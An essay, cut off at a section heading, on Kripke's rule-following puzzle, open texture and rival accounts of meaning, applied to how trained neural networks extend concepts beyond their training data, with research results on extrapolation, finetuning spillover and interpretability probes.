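Guardo argues that philosophers understate Kripke's challenge when they present it as a puzzle about new cases. In a footnote, Kripke imagines someone who has thought of every sum in advance and told themselves to answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57, but the sceptic can reinterpret that instruction too. Guardo's own example is a function called "grus", which gave the sum of two numbers in the past but always gives 5 now. Even if a community has answered 112 to 56 + 56 countless times, its record fits grus as well as plus, so the sceptic can still challenge the same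 answer today.

If Guardo is right, Kripke's argument gives no special reason to worry about inputs outside the training support, because it applies equally to familiar ones. Anyone who thinks a concept is settled in ordinary cases and open only in new ones must reject the sceptic's conclusion about ordinary cases.

### Dispositions

A person who has never added 68 and 57 may still be disposed to answer 125. According to reductive dispositionalism, such dispositions determine what a speaker means, so someone means addition by "+" if they are disposed to respond with the sum. This reply is attractive because dispositions seem to extend to cases that have never come up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems for it.

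The first is that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so large that a person would die before grasping them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay long before it arrived, and that a person might have similar extended dispositions. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could have the same physical make-up there as here, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to handle such numbers. A person with such a brain would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from this that the person has the potential to be world champion.

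The second problem is error. Suppose that Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and has made a mistake. But if Smith's dispositions determine the meaning, Smith means some other function, for which 28 is correct. Jared Warren responds by counting only stable dispositions in normal conditions, when the speaker is sober, rested and clear-headed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this works, because a clear-headed person who gives the sum might still mean a quus-like function and be answering wrongly. To rule this out, the description of normal conditions would have to specify that the person means addition, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

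The third problem is that a disposition determines at most what a person would say, while a meaning is supposed to determine what they should say to be consistent with their earlier use.

Guardo adds a dilemma for the dispositionalist. If dispositions have no dates built into them, even a community that had displayed all its dispositions about "+" would not have distinguished plus from grus. If they do have dates built in, the dispositionalist has assumed the distinction the sceptic asked for.

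The dispositional reply always gives an answer for a classifier, because the classifier will return some label for the half-and-half bicycle, and an engineer can run it to find out which. But if that label were correct simply because the classifier returns it, the classifier could never make a mistake, even when glare makes it label a red bicycle blue. So we need a further argument to treat the classifier's behaviour outside the support as what the concept requires.

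### Natural properties

David Lewis argued that what a word means depends partly on the properties it could refer to. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) responds to Hilary Putnam's argument that almost any world can satisfy a consistent theory in countless ways, so our words have countless possible interpretations. Anything we add to exclude the unwanted interpretations needs interpreting too, so Lewis concluded that at least one constraint must come from outside our stipulations. He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them really resemble one another, and that more natural properties are more eligible as referents. Grue is still eligible to some degree, since Lewis managed to refer to it, but an interpretation that assigns it to a word is worse in that respect.

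Lewis treats quus in the same way. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that adding means going on as before when the numbers get large, while "quadding is worse by a disjunction". The speaker need not have ruled out quus in thought, because addition is the correct interpretation unless something about the speaker favours quus.

Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, explains how this might work. Lewis measures a property's naturalness by the length of its shortest definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, for which fundamental physics is the best guide. An interpretation of a language must balance eligibility, meaning the naturalness of the properties it assigns to words, against fit with how people use those words. As a toy measure of length, Williams suggests counting the logical connectives in a definition. If "green",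 "blue" and "examined before t" were all basic terms, "green" would need no connectives. "Grue" would need four, because a grue thing is examined before t *and* green, *or* *not* examined before t *and* blue. In a language whose basic terms were "grue" and "bleen", the count would be reversed. The measure therefore favours green only if one vocabulary is objectively privileged over the other, as Lewis believed.

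The Stanford Encyclopedia reviews several objections to the theory. Boghossian sees no single notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. People also seem to know what they mean by "+" without inferring anything about the structure of the world, which is puzzling if that structure helps determine the meaning. And the theory seems to give speakers little role in choosing what their words refer to.

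Naturalness also doesn't settle the case of the bicycle. It might eliminate "go by the front half except on Tuesdays", but it leaves a tie between "red if the front half is red" and "red if the rear half is red", the rules that people are most likely to disagree about. Their definitions are the same length, and neither is more disjunctive.

### Communal practice

In Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about a speaker makes it true that they meant addition, and asks instead when other people may say that they did. Others may say that Jones means addition if Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and if any wrong answers look like ordinary slips. These conditions make such statements useful to, for instance, a customer who wants five apples and needs to know which grocers count as other people do.

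But the community, like the speaker, has worked out only finitely many sums, and Guardo describes a version of quus that differs from addition only above a number so large that nobody has ever thought of it. Wright (1984) accepts that communal agreement can support a thin notion of correct usage, but holds that the community is no better than a lone speaker at establishing objective meaning. Another objection is that the reply is incoherent. Even if "Jones means addition" does not state a fact, some rule must determine when it is appropriate to say it, and the sceptic can ask which rule that is.

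In a new case, speakers have no existing practice to agree or disagree with. The community could count "red" as correct for the half-and-half bicycle once most of its members had called it red. But then the whole community could never be wrong about a new case. If it could be wrong, something other than agreement must determine the right answer.

George Wilson draws a milder conclusion from Kripke's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it refutes only the idea that speakers attach a word in advance to a property that then serves as a standard for all later use. On his view, what people mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time". Critics reply that this makes meaning too subjective, or that the sceptic's challenge applies to Wilson's view as well. If his view can be defended, a word could have a settled use in familiar cases while its use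 in others was still to be worked out.

### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann had already proposed a view of this kind in *Verifiability* (1945). Suppose someone sees a cat in the next room, and the animal later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. They could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and the ordinary use of "cat" does not determine which they should call it. Waismann called this feature of empirical concepts open texture.

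Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already hesitate over some of the shades they see. "Gold" may cause no hesitation in actual use, but it has open texture because someone could discover a substance that passes every chemical test for gold and yet emits a new kind of radiation. More precise rules can reduce vagueness, but they can't eliminate open texture, because whoever writes the rules can guard only against possibilities they have thought of. For a learned concept, vague cases can lie well inside the support, whereas open texture concerns cases that past experience didn't include. Waismann held that geometrical descriptions, unlike empirical ones, can be complete. Once a triangle's three sides are given, no later discovery could make us wonder whether it is a triangle. Someone can therefore accept that "cat" has open texture and still hold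 that addition has an answer for every pair of numbers.

J. L. Austin made a similar point in *Other Minds* (1946). Suppose we have made sure that a bird is a real goldfinch, and it then explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. According to Austin, we wouldn't say we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch. Instead, "we don't know what to say. Words literally fail us." Austin is describing how speakers would react, which leaves open whether they don't know what to say because no answer exists or because they don't yet know enough about the bird.

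Kripke and Putnam later gave an influential reason to think an answer often does exist. On their account, "gold" applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people originally called gold. If that nature is having atoms with 79 protons, then a substance made of such atoms is gold, whatever radiation it emits, and speakers who hesitate to call it gold just don't know that it is. The account works well when the samples share one underlying nature that matters to speakers. It works less well for "jade", which covers two chemically different minerals, and it doesn't obviously help with a bicycle, whose paint has no hidden nature that would settle whether to go by the front or the rear.

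### Personal identity and science fiction

Philosophers often test accounts of personal identity on imaginary cases, such as surgeons transplanting the two halves of a brain into two different bodies. W. V. O. Quine questioned this method in a 1972 review of a collection on identity. He wrote that asking what being the same person logically requires in unprecedented circumstances suggests that words have "some logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with". People have needed to recognise friends, keep promises and punish offenders, and in all of those cases one body went with one continuous set of memories, so they never needed a rule for cases where bodies and memories don't match in this way.

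Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that imaginary cases provoke strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves rather than words. Someone about to enter a machine that will destroy their body and build an exact copy on Mars wants to know whether they will survive, not how to use the phrase "same person". This is a serious objection to treating the question as merely verbal. But strong beliefs about a case don't show that the concept already covered it, because speakers can be equally confident of opposite answers.

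### Mark Wilson's islanders

In *Predicate Meets Property* (1982), Mark Wilson imagines an isolated people who have a word for birds and have never seen an aeroplane. In one version, they first see an aeroplane as it comes down from the sky. They call it a great silver bird, and from then on they count aeroplanes as birds. In the other version, they first find the aeroplane lying in the jungle and take it for a strange kind of house. When they later see aeroplanes in flight, they don't call them birds. In both versions, they think they are using the word as they always have.

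The two histories are the same until the aeroplane arrives. In both, the islanders have made the same statements about the same animals and have the same dispositions. They would call an aeroplane a "bird" if they first met one in the air, but not if they first met one on the ground. An appeal to dispositions therefore gives different answers to whether "bird" already covered aeroplanes, depending on how the islanders first meet one.

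If the islanders had mainly used "bird" to point out things overhead, the class of flying things would fit their past use as well as a biological group would, since the difference between the two had never mattered on the island. A defender of natural properties could reply that "bird" always referred to the biological group, so the islanders are mistaken when they apply it to aeroplanes. That reply would be convincing if their use of the word had depended on ancestry or anatomy. De Benedetto (2022), in *Frameworks, Models, and Case Studies*, groups Wilson's account with Waismann's as indeterminate models of conceptual change. Unlike in Waismann's cat example, nobody in the islanders' story hesitates or makes a deliberate choice, and the concept acquires an extension through an accident of timing that its users don't notice.

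### Rival accounts of the good

Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) applies a similar idea to morality. It starts from the statistical fact that even when two qualities are closely correlated, the person who has the most of one usually doesn't have the most of the other. People with a strong grip tend to have strong arms, for instance, but the person with the strongest grip probably doesn't have the strongest arms. Rival accounts of what is good diverge in much the same way. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values achievement can both want to cure diseases and prevent famines, but they disagree about a future in which everyone spends their life in drugged bliss. Alexander compares the accounts to railway lines that share a track through the city and then branch off to different suburbs.

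Two accounts of the good can disagree more as the number of options grows, even if the accounts themselves stay the same. Suppose that both accounts score every option, and that the scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. If we pick two options at random, the same one scores higher on both accounts 86% of the time. If we choose the best of ten options by the first account, its score on the second account is on average 0.15 standard deviations below the highest of the ten. If we choose the best of a million, the average shortfall is 0.49. The shortfall grows because a wider search finds more extreme options, and the accounts agree less about those.

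In this example the two accounts already disagree about 14% of ordinary pairs, so a study of ordinary judgments could reveal which account people follow. The problem is harder when the accounts agree on every case that people have met, as the two rules for bicycles do. Alexander suspects that ordinary moral judgments leave the same problem for very different futures, and that finding a morality fit for such futures is harder than finding the one that people already use. A moral realist would disagree, because on that view ordinary judgments imperfectly track a truth about the good, and one of the diverging accounts is right.

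### Three verdicts on an off-support case

These arguments support three different verdicts on whether a concept applies to an off-support input.

| Verdict | "The half-and-half bicycle is red", before anyone decides | What a decision does |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden right answer | True or false, whether or not anyone knows which | Gets the answer right or wrong |
| No answer until a choice is made | Neither true nor false | Gives the concept an answer it lacked |
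| Several equally good answers | True on some acceptable extensions and false on others | Adopts one extension, though the others fit past use equally well |

Lewis's theory supports the first verdict wherever one candidate is clearly the most natural. Waismann's cat and Wilson's islanders support the second. The third is the most plausible when we can already list the candidates and they are evenly matched, as with the two rules for bicycles. The third verdict also leaves some questions settled. Whichever half we go by, the half-and-half bicycle is either red or blue and not both, although the two rules give it different colors.

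The history of the word "mass" illustrates all three verdicts. Modern physics distinguishes rest mass, which is the same for every observer, from relativistic mass, which also includes the energy of motion. For a body moving at the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the two differ by about five parts in a billion. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 2.3 times rest mass. Isaac Newton and his successors dealt only with slow bodies, so their use of "mass" fits both. On the first verdict, Newton meant rest mass all along. Williams observes that we tend to interpret him this way because physicists now generally use "mass" for rest mass. On the second, "mass" had no definite application to fast particles until physicists adopted a convention. Hartry Field argued for the third in 1973, claiming that the older word was indeterminate between the two. No experiment could decide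 between these views, because their supporters agree about how every particle moves.

Feeling that one has discovered the answer doesn't decide between them either. Both groups of islanders would say they had recognised what an aeroplane was, and if there had been a hidden right answer, at least one group would be wrong.

Whether past use settles a case can also differ from one off-support input to another. Kripke's imagined speaker had never worked out 68 + 57, but almost everyone accepts that 125 was the right answer before the speaker gave it. Few people would be as confident that past use of "red" had already settled whether the word applies to the half-and-half bicycle, although both cases had probability zero in the speaker's experience.

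## The extension a trained network happens to have

The weights of a trained image classifier, which are the numbers that training adjusts, determine an output for every possible grid of pixels. The classifier therefore has an extension even on inputs whose label the training data did not determine.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one rule over others that fit the data equally well. Its sources in a neural network include the architecture (the sequence of calculations the network performs), the input format, the training algorithm, any penalty on large weights, and the random initial weights. Two networks that differ in only one of these can give the same answers throughout the training support but different answers outside it.

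Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, show this by varying the input format. They trained two networks with the same architecture to compute sin(x) for x between −π and π, then tested them on x between π and 3π. One network received x itself, and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x). Both had an average error of 0.3% on the training range. On the test range, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was 0.3%.

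The second format works because x and x + 2π have the same sine and cosine, so every test input has the same description as some training input. In that format the test inputs are inside the support, much as tomorrow's emeralds are when the description leaves out the date. But the training data did not show that the format was appropriate. The polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

stays within 0.007 of sin(x) throughout the training range. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the polynomial had been the true curve, the network with the sine and cosine inputs would have had an error of nearly 100% on the test range.

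Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on how well anyone could choose between two such curves using data from the training range. Suppose that the curves differ there by ε (as a root mean square) and that each of n observations includes random noise with standard deviation σ. Any method of choosing then has, for at least one of the curves, a chance of success of at most

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0014. With 100 observations and noise of 0.1, the limit is 53%, barely better than a coin toss. A million observations would separate these two curves, because they differ slightly inside the range. No number of observations would separate two curves that agreed there exactly.

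### Straight lines far from the data

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph has two straight pieces. A network of ReLUs computes a function with many straight pieces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained such networks on several kinds of curve and fitted straight lines to their predictions along directions from the origin. Almost as soon as the training range ended, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

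They proved a version of this for very wide networks with two layers, trained in very small steps. Let v be a direction from the origin, t the distance already travelled along it, and h a further distance. Then

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βh as t → ∞

where the slope β depends on the direction and on the training data. The departure from a straight line shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Suppose, for example, that a network learns x² from values between −3 and 3 and then continues along the slope that the curve has at 3, which is 6. At x = 10 it returns 9 + 6 × 7 = 51, when the right answer is 100.

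The bias towards straight lines helps when the true function is linear, but only if the training data are varied enough. Xu and colleagues prove that the network recovers a linear function everywhere if the training support extends in every direction from the origin. When one input never varied in training, or was always positive, their networks often extrapolated wrongly. They compare such training data to photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. If bicycles are recorded by the redness of their front and rear halves, a training set of all-red and all-blue frames also fails the condition, because its points lie along a single line.

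*Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains the pattern by the points where the straight pieces meet. More training data place these points better, which reduces the error inside the training range. Outside the range, no data exist to create new points, so the outermost piece continues forever as a sloping line or a constant, depending on the type of unit.

A later result limits the claim about straight lines to certain architectures. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analysed infinitely wide networks trained until the loss stops falling. Without layer norm, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread, some training sets lead to average outputs that grow without limit as the input moves away from the data. With a single layer norm anywhere in the network, the average output stays within a fixed bound however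 far the input moves. In their experiments with small networks trained on a wave, a straight line and a parabola, the networks without layer norm continued the trend at the edge of the data, and those with it soon levelled off. Transformers, the networks behind language models, normally include layer norm or a similar operation, so there is little reason to expect them to extrapolate in straight lines.

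The bound also depends on how training finds the weights. Ziomek and colleagues show that a network with layer norm can have weights that minimise the training loss but give arbitrarily large outputs far from the data. Gradient descent, the standard training method, does not reach those weights from ordinary starting values, so the architecture and training loss alone do not determine the extension.

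### Drift towards a constant answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern in networks with large inputs such as images. They trained networks on eight collections of images or text and tested them on unusual inputs, such as sketches of objects that the training set showed only in photographs. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple second model to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the second model could tell the two apart, the closer the first network's outputs came to a single constant answer.

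That constant was approximately the best answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input:

f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ ℓ(f, yᵢ)

where the sum runs over the N training labels yᵢ. For a classifier that gives a probability for each label, f* is usually just the frequency of each label in the training data. In the five-bicycle example, 61.9% of the frames are red. A network that drifted all the way to the constant would therefore give "red" a probability of about 62% for any sufficiently strange picture, and would return "red" if it had to choose.

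Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a signal that shrinks from one layer to the next. Each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few patterns in the values that reach it, and unusual inputs match these patterns poorly. The output then comes mainly from constants that the layers add regardless of the input, and together these constants produce roughly the answer f*.

The drift has exceptions. It did not occur for images of digits that the researchers had altered to mislead the network. In another network, which estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces, blurring the photographs moved the estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise raised them and moved them further from it. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A strange input can therefore strongly trigger a learned pattern that no longer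 indicates what it did in training.

The straight-line and constant results are compatible because they describe different departures from the data. The straight-line theorem applies as an input's numerical values grow without limit. The constant result concerns inputs such as sketches and blurred faces, which have pixel values in the usual range but in an unusual arrangement.

Developers train a language model on a large body of text and then finetune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. The model's default answer depends on this smaller set. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, finetuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and classed a question as unfamiliar if the original model did badly on it. In one version of the data, the target answers to both familiar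 and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As new questions became less familiar, the answers of the model finetuned on the first version approached an even spread, and those of the model finetuned on the second approached half B and half C.

The researchers could set the default by choosing the targets for unfamiliar questions. When they used "I don't know" as the target for these questions, the finetuned model gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets without regard to familiarity, familiarity did not affect how often the model gave that answer.

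### Addition modulo 1,000

A network's extension can also be an exact rule that nobody intended. In *It Ain't That Bad*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 10,000 sums of numbers with up to three digits. The networks soon answered almost all other sums of that size correctly, but their accuracy on sums of longer numbers was 0% throughout training.

The wrong answers followed a pattern. For 1,349 + 2,705 the network gave 1,054, which is 349 + 705. The team then ran it on every pair of numbers below 10,000, which makes 100 million pairs, and its outputs matched

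(a mod 1,000) + (b mod 1,000)

on all of them. Here "a mod 1,000" is the remainder after dividing a by 1,000, so the network in effect deleted the thousands digit of each number before adding. Like Kripke's quus, this function agrees with addition on every sum in the training distribution. A network trained on multiplication deleted the same digits and gave 32,768 for 3,128 × 4,256, which is 128 × 256.

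This could happen because every number was written with five digits, with leading zeros where necessary, and the thousands digit was always zero in training. The data didn't show how any other digit there should affect the sum. The same thing happened when the researchers kept a different place at zero. The table shows the results of applying the rules they found to sample sums.

| Place that was always zero in training | Sum | What the network computes | Correct answer |
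|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 1,349 + 2,705 | 349 + 705 = 1,054 | 4,054 |
| Tens | 349 + 705 | 309 + 705 = 1,014 | 1,054 |
| Units | 349 + 705 | 340 + 700 = 1,040 | 1,054 |

The rule for longer sums stayed the same when the team used larger networks or up to 50,000 training sums, which they took as a sign that the finding might carry over to large language models. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that the rule depends on how the transformer represents each digit's position. Absolute position encoding gives every place its own marker, so what the network learns about the hundreds place need not apply to the thousands place. Relative position encoding represents only the distances between digits, so the same procedure applies in every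 column. The paper argues that absolute encoding leads to the rule that deletes digits and that relative encoding leads mostly to true addition.

With relative encoding, the remaining errors come from long chains of carrying. A network trained on n-digit sums can take account of only about n columns at a time, so it may fail when a carry must pass through more columns. The researchers estimate that the probability of this in longer sums is less than 1 in 10ⁿ⁻¹, or less than 1% for networks trained on three-digit sums. Their argument also applies to the Abacus Embeddings of *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), which give the same marker to all digits of the same significance, such as the tens digits of both numbers.

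Whether deleting the higher digits is a mistake depends on the task. Suppose the network has to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 100. The remainder for 1,349 + 2,705 is 54, and so is the remainder for 349 + 705, because only the last two digits matter. If the divisor is 101, the remainders are 14 and 44. Xu and colleagues report that networks trained on short numbers extend the first task to longer numbers perfectly and fail on the second, with either kind of position encoding. The training data alone are not enough to tell which of the two tasks has an extension that suits the network's bias.

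### Two rules for strings of brackets

In the addition experiments, networks of several sizes learned the same extension, but other training sets lead similar networks to different extensions. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data, because every training string satisfied both or neither. The first rule is that a valid string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second also requires the brackets to be properly nested, as in "(())". The test strings, such as ")(", satisfied only the first rule.

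All 270 networks correctly classified at least 99% of strings like the training ones. On the test strings, most followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule fairly consistently. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on their settings and on the random seed that determined their starting weights. A penalty on large weights made the nesting rule more common in two-layer networks and the counting rule more common in three-layer networks. This makes it harder to defend the idea that training finds the simplest rule, because which rule is simplest seems to depend on the network.

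A few one-layer networks called a test string valid if it began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this rule on ordinary strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training, and that later training suppressed it only on inputs like the training strings. If so, even a correct account of how a network classifies inputs in the training support might not describe what it does elsewhere.

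### Two multiplication tables that partly agree

Another experiment used pairs of groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, subject to a few conditions, and its multiplication table lists the results. The 24 ways of rearranging four objects form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Half of these rearrangements are even, meaning they can be made with an even number of swaps. A second group also has 24 elements, each consisting of one of the 12 even rearrangements and a switch that is on or off.

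The two groups can share one set of labels. Every rearrangement of four objects is either even or an even rearrangement combined with one fixed swap, so we can use the switch to record whether that swap is present. With these labels, the two tables agree whenever the first element's switch is off and in some of the other cases, for a total of 336 of the 576 entries.

Researchers trained 10,000 small networks, with different random starting weights, on only the entries where the two tables agree. About 6.5% completed the table for the rearrangements of four objects, 0.5% completed the other table, and 93% completed neither. Most of the networks that completed neither memorised the training entries and gave varied answers elsewhere, and these answers were generally not just a mix of the two tables.

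Those networks were not just bad at generalising. In a similar experiment with two groups of 120 elements, the researchers trained networks on a random 60% of the entries where the tables agree. The networks always learned to answer the other 40% correctly, but most still completed neither table. Success on unseen inputs from the support was therefore a poor guide to what a network would do outside it.

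The researchers checked whether three measures of complexity could predict which table a network would complete: the final training loss, the overall size of the weights, and the local learning coefficient, which is lower when the weights have more freedom to vary before the loss rises. Networks that completed the table of rearrangements tended to score lower on all three. Networks that completed the other table tended to have a higher loss and coefficient, though both were still typically lower than in networks that completed neither.

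The measures were therefore somewhat predictive, but many networks that completed neither table also had low scores. The final loss and the coefficient were so closely correlated that the experiment could not show which of them mattered. The researchers also found no measure of a group's complexity that predicted which table a network would complete. With one other pair of groups, the only table that networks completed was the one in which the order of the elements makes no difference. That table looks simpler, but this result did not lead to a general rule.

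An extension can also change after a network has learned it. The researchers took networks that had learned the whole table for the rearrangements of five objects and trained them further on only the entries where that table agreed with a rival table. About 7% of the networks lost part of what they had learned about the other entries, while still answering all the training entries correctly.

### Language models trained where two behaviours coincide

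Similar changes occur in large language models. In one set of experiments, researchers gave a model (usually a version of Qwen with 235 billion parameters) questions with a tag naming the language to answer in. The model initially followed the tags. The researchers then finetuned it on questions tagged "English", with English answers written by another model. These examples fit both "follow the tag" and "always answer in English". After finetuning, the model tended to answer in English even when the tag was "Spanish". It did not copy this behaviour from the model that wrote the answers, which followed Spanish tags.

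Small changes to the prompts altered the result:

| Instruction in the training prompts | Instruction in the new prompts | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in English | Answer in Spanish | Tended to answer in English |
| Answer in Spanish | Answer in English | Still obeyed the tag |
| Answer in English, French or German, as tagged | Answer in Spanish | Still obeyed the tag |
| Answer in English, British English or Scottish English, as tagged | Answer in Spanish | Tended to answer in some form of English |
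| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Still obeyed the instruction |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Tended to mention plants |

The change in behaviour was not just a general decline, because the researchers counted it only if the model kept at least 90% of its earlier performance on a broad test of knowledge. They later added tests of mathematics and instruction-following. The change generally still occurred when unrelated instruction-following examples made up 90% of the training data. A Spanish tag was outside the support only in the last stage of training. The model had already learned to obey such tags, so the new data changed its behaviour on inputs that the data did not include.

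A penalty on large weights partly explains this. Suppose a model decides whether to answer in English from the score w · s + b, where s is 1 for an English tag and 0 for a Spanish one. It starts with w = 1 and b = 0, so its score is 1 for English and 0 for Spanish. If every training prompt has an English tag, the score is right whenever w + b = 1. Among these solutions, a penalty on w² + b² is smallest at w = b = 1/2. There, the score for an English tag is still 1, but the score for a Spanish tag has risen from 0 to 1/2. If the training prompts included both tags, only w = 1 and b = 0 would give the right score for each, and a small penalty would change these values only slightly.

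This fits the finding that varied tags protected the old behaviour, since a model that has to distinguish English, French and German can't ignore the tag. But it doesn't explain why other abilities survived when the training prompts never used them, or why training on Spanish had no similar effect. The researchers thought the reason might be that the model had been trained on much more English text, but found this unsatisfying. They could describe general tendencies, but their best guess was that no short theory would predict every case.

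### Narrow training with broad effects

In the experiments with tags, the training and test prompts differed by only a few words, but finetuning on one subject can also affect a model's answers on quite different subjects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat finetuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 on 200 dry questions about economics. The answers were factually defensible but leaned right in one version and left in the other. The finetuned models then moved in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, while their general abilities stayed intact. Finetuning on questions about workplace policy or personal finance had similar effects.

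The economics answers fit both a narrow rule, "lean right on economics", and a broad one, "lean right on everything". The broad result plausibly occurs because right-leaning opinions on different topics go together in the text the model first trained on. Its inductive bias would then come partly from that text, and a small set of later examples would select among patterns it had already learned.

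Effects of this kind can be quite regular. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines models finetuned to show a certain character, such as a sycophant, in one subject area. The more often the character appeared in that area, the more often it appeared in others. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, this relationship was nearly linear across five models. Predictions for a model left out of the fit accounted for a median of 94% of the variation for the sycophantic character, but only 67% for one that gave unsafe answers. An engineer could use such a relationship to estimate how far a trait will spread, but not to decide whether that spread is desirable.

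### Whether the network's extension is the right one

A trained network's extension to new cases may be incorrect. The small transformers, for example, gave 1,054 for 1,349 + 2,705, when the answer is 4,054. Training data and architecture don't always determine a single extension, either. The 10,000 networks trained on the two multiplication tables shared both, but they ended up with many different extensions because their starting weights differed. Comparing many training runs can reveal such disagreement, but it doesn't show which run, if any, is right.

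A defender can reply that people also rely on inductive biases to extend their concepts. Children who learn addition from a few hundred sums apply it to new numbers, and nobody thinks they should have learned a rule that deletes the thousands digit. If a network's biases were similar to people's, its answers to new cases would be good evidence of what people would say, though they would not be right by definition.

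The evidence for such a similarity is mixed. Li and colleagues also trained 79 transformers to turn English statements into questions. To form a question from "The child who can swim has eaten", English speakers move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, which gives "Has the child who can swim eaten?" A cruder rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Can the child who swim has eaten?" The training sentences fitted both rules. On new sentences, some of the networks followed the English speakers' rule and others followed the cruder one. Architecture also matters. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), an older type of network, which processes a string one symbol at a time, consistently learned the nesting rule for brackets, while transformers varied.

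Large language models are more likely to have human-like biases, because they learn from text people wrote. In tests where people and language models had to work out an ambiguously described task, the largest models trained with human feedback did at least as well as the people. This shows that these models can often identify what someone intended, but not that they would choose as people would when nobody's intention determines the answer.

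A bias that reflects human text can also make a model generalize in ways its trainers didn't want. The model finetuned on economics may have picked up a real tendency for certain opinions to go together, but someone who wants conservative answers about taxation hasn't asked for conservative tastes in music. The trainers needed a bias that matched the purpose of their examples.

The defender's reply also assumes that people share a bias for the network to match. They do for addition, since almost everyone extends it to larger numbers in the same way. But the child's parents may disagree about whether the half-and-half bicycle is red, and then a network that matched one parent's answer would contradict the other's.

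## What internal features detect on unfamiliar inputs

A network's answers reveal its extension only on inputs that someone has tried. Researchers therefore look inside networks for a part that represents a concept such as colour or deception, hoping to use it as a detector on new inputs. But they name the part after what it does on some dataset, and the name may not describe what it does on other inputs. Suppose a bicycle classifier contains one unit that responds to red in the front half of the frame and another that responds to red in the rear half. On photographs of single-coloured bicycles, both units respond to exactly the red ones, so a researcher would label both "red". On a bicycle with only one half of its frame red, only one of the units responds.

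### How researchers label parts of a network

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. The simplest way to attach a concept to them is to pick one, called a neuron or unit, and find the inputs that make it largest. The researcher then names the neuron after what those inputs have in common.

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads many activations at once. To build one for truth, a researcher records the activations h that a language model produces on true and false statements, then fits weights w so that

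p = σ(w · (h − μ))

is close to 1 for the true statements and to 0 for the false ones. Here μ is the average of the recorded activations, and σ converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

The data may not determine this direction. For example, suppose the activations are the redness of a bicycle's front and rear halves, and that all-red and all-blue bicycles are equally common. Any single-coloured bicycle gets the same score under the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), but a bicycle with a red front and a blue rear scores 1 (red), 0 (undecided) and −1 (blue) respectively.

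A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives its training objective, which is to minimise

E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁]

where x is the list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, ‖f‖₁ is the total size of the features, and λ sets how strongly training favours zeros. The features often match recognisable things, such as particular words or grammatical structures, and researchers label them by their strongest examples. Because E is an average over activations from a dataset, the null-set argument applies to it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) likewise notes that the objective does not explicitly guarantee how features behave outside the training distribution.

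### A neuron with three labels
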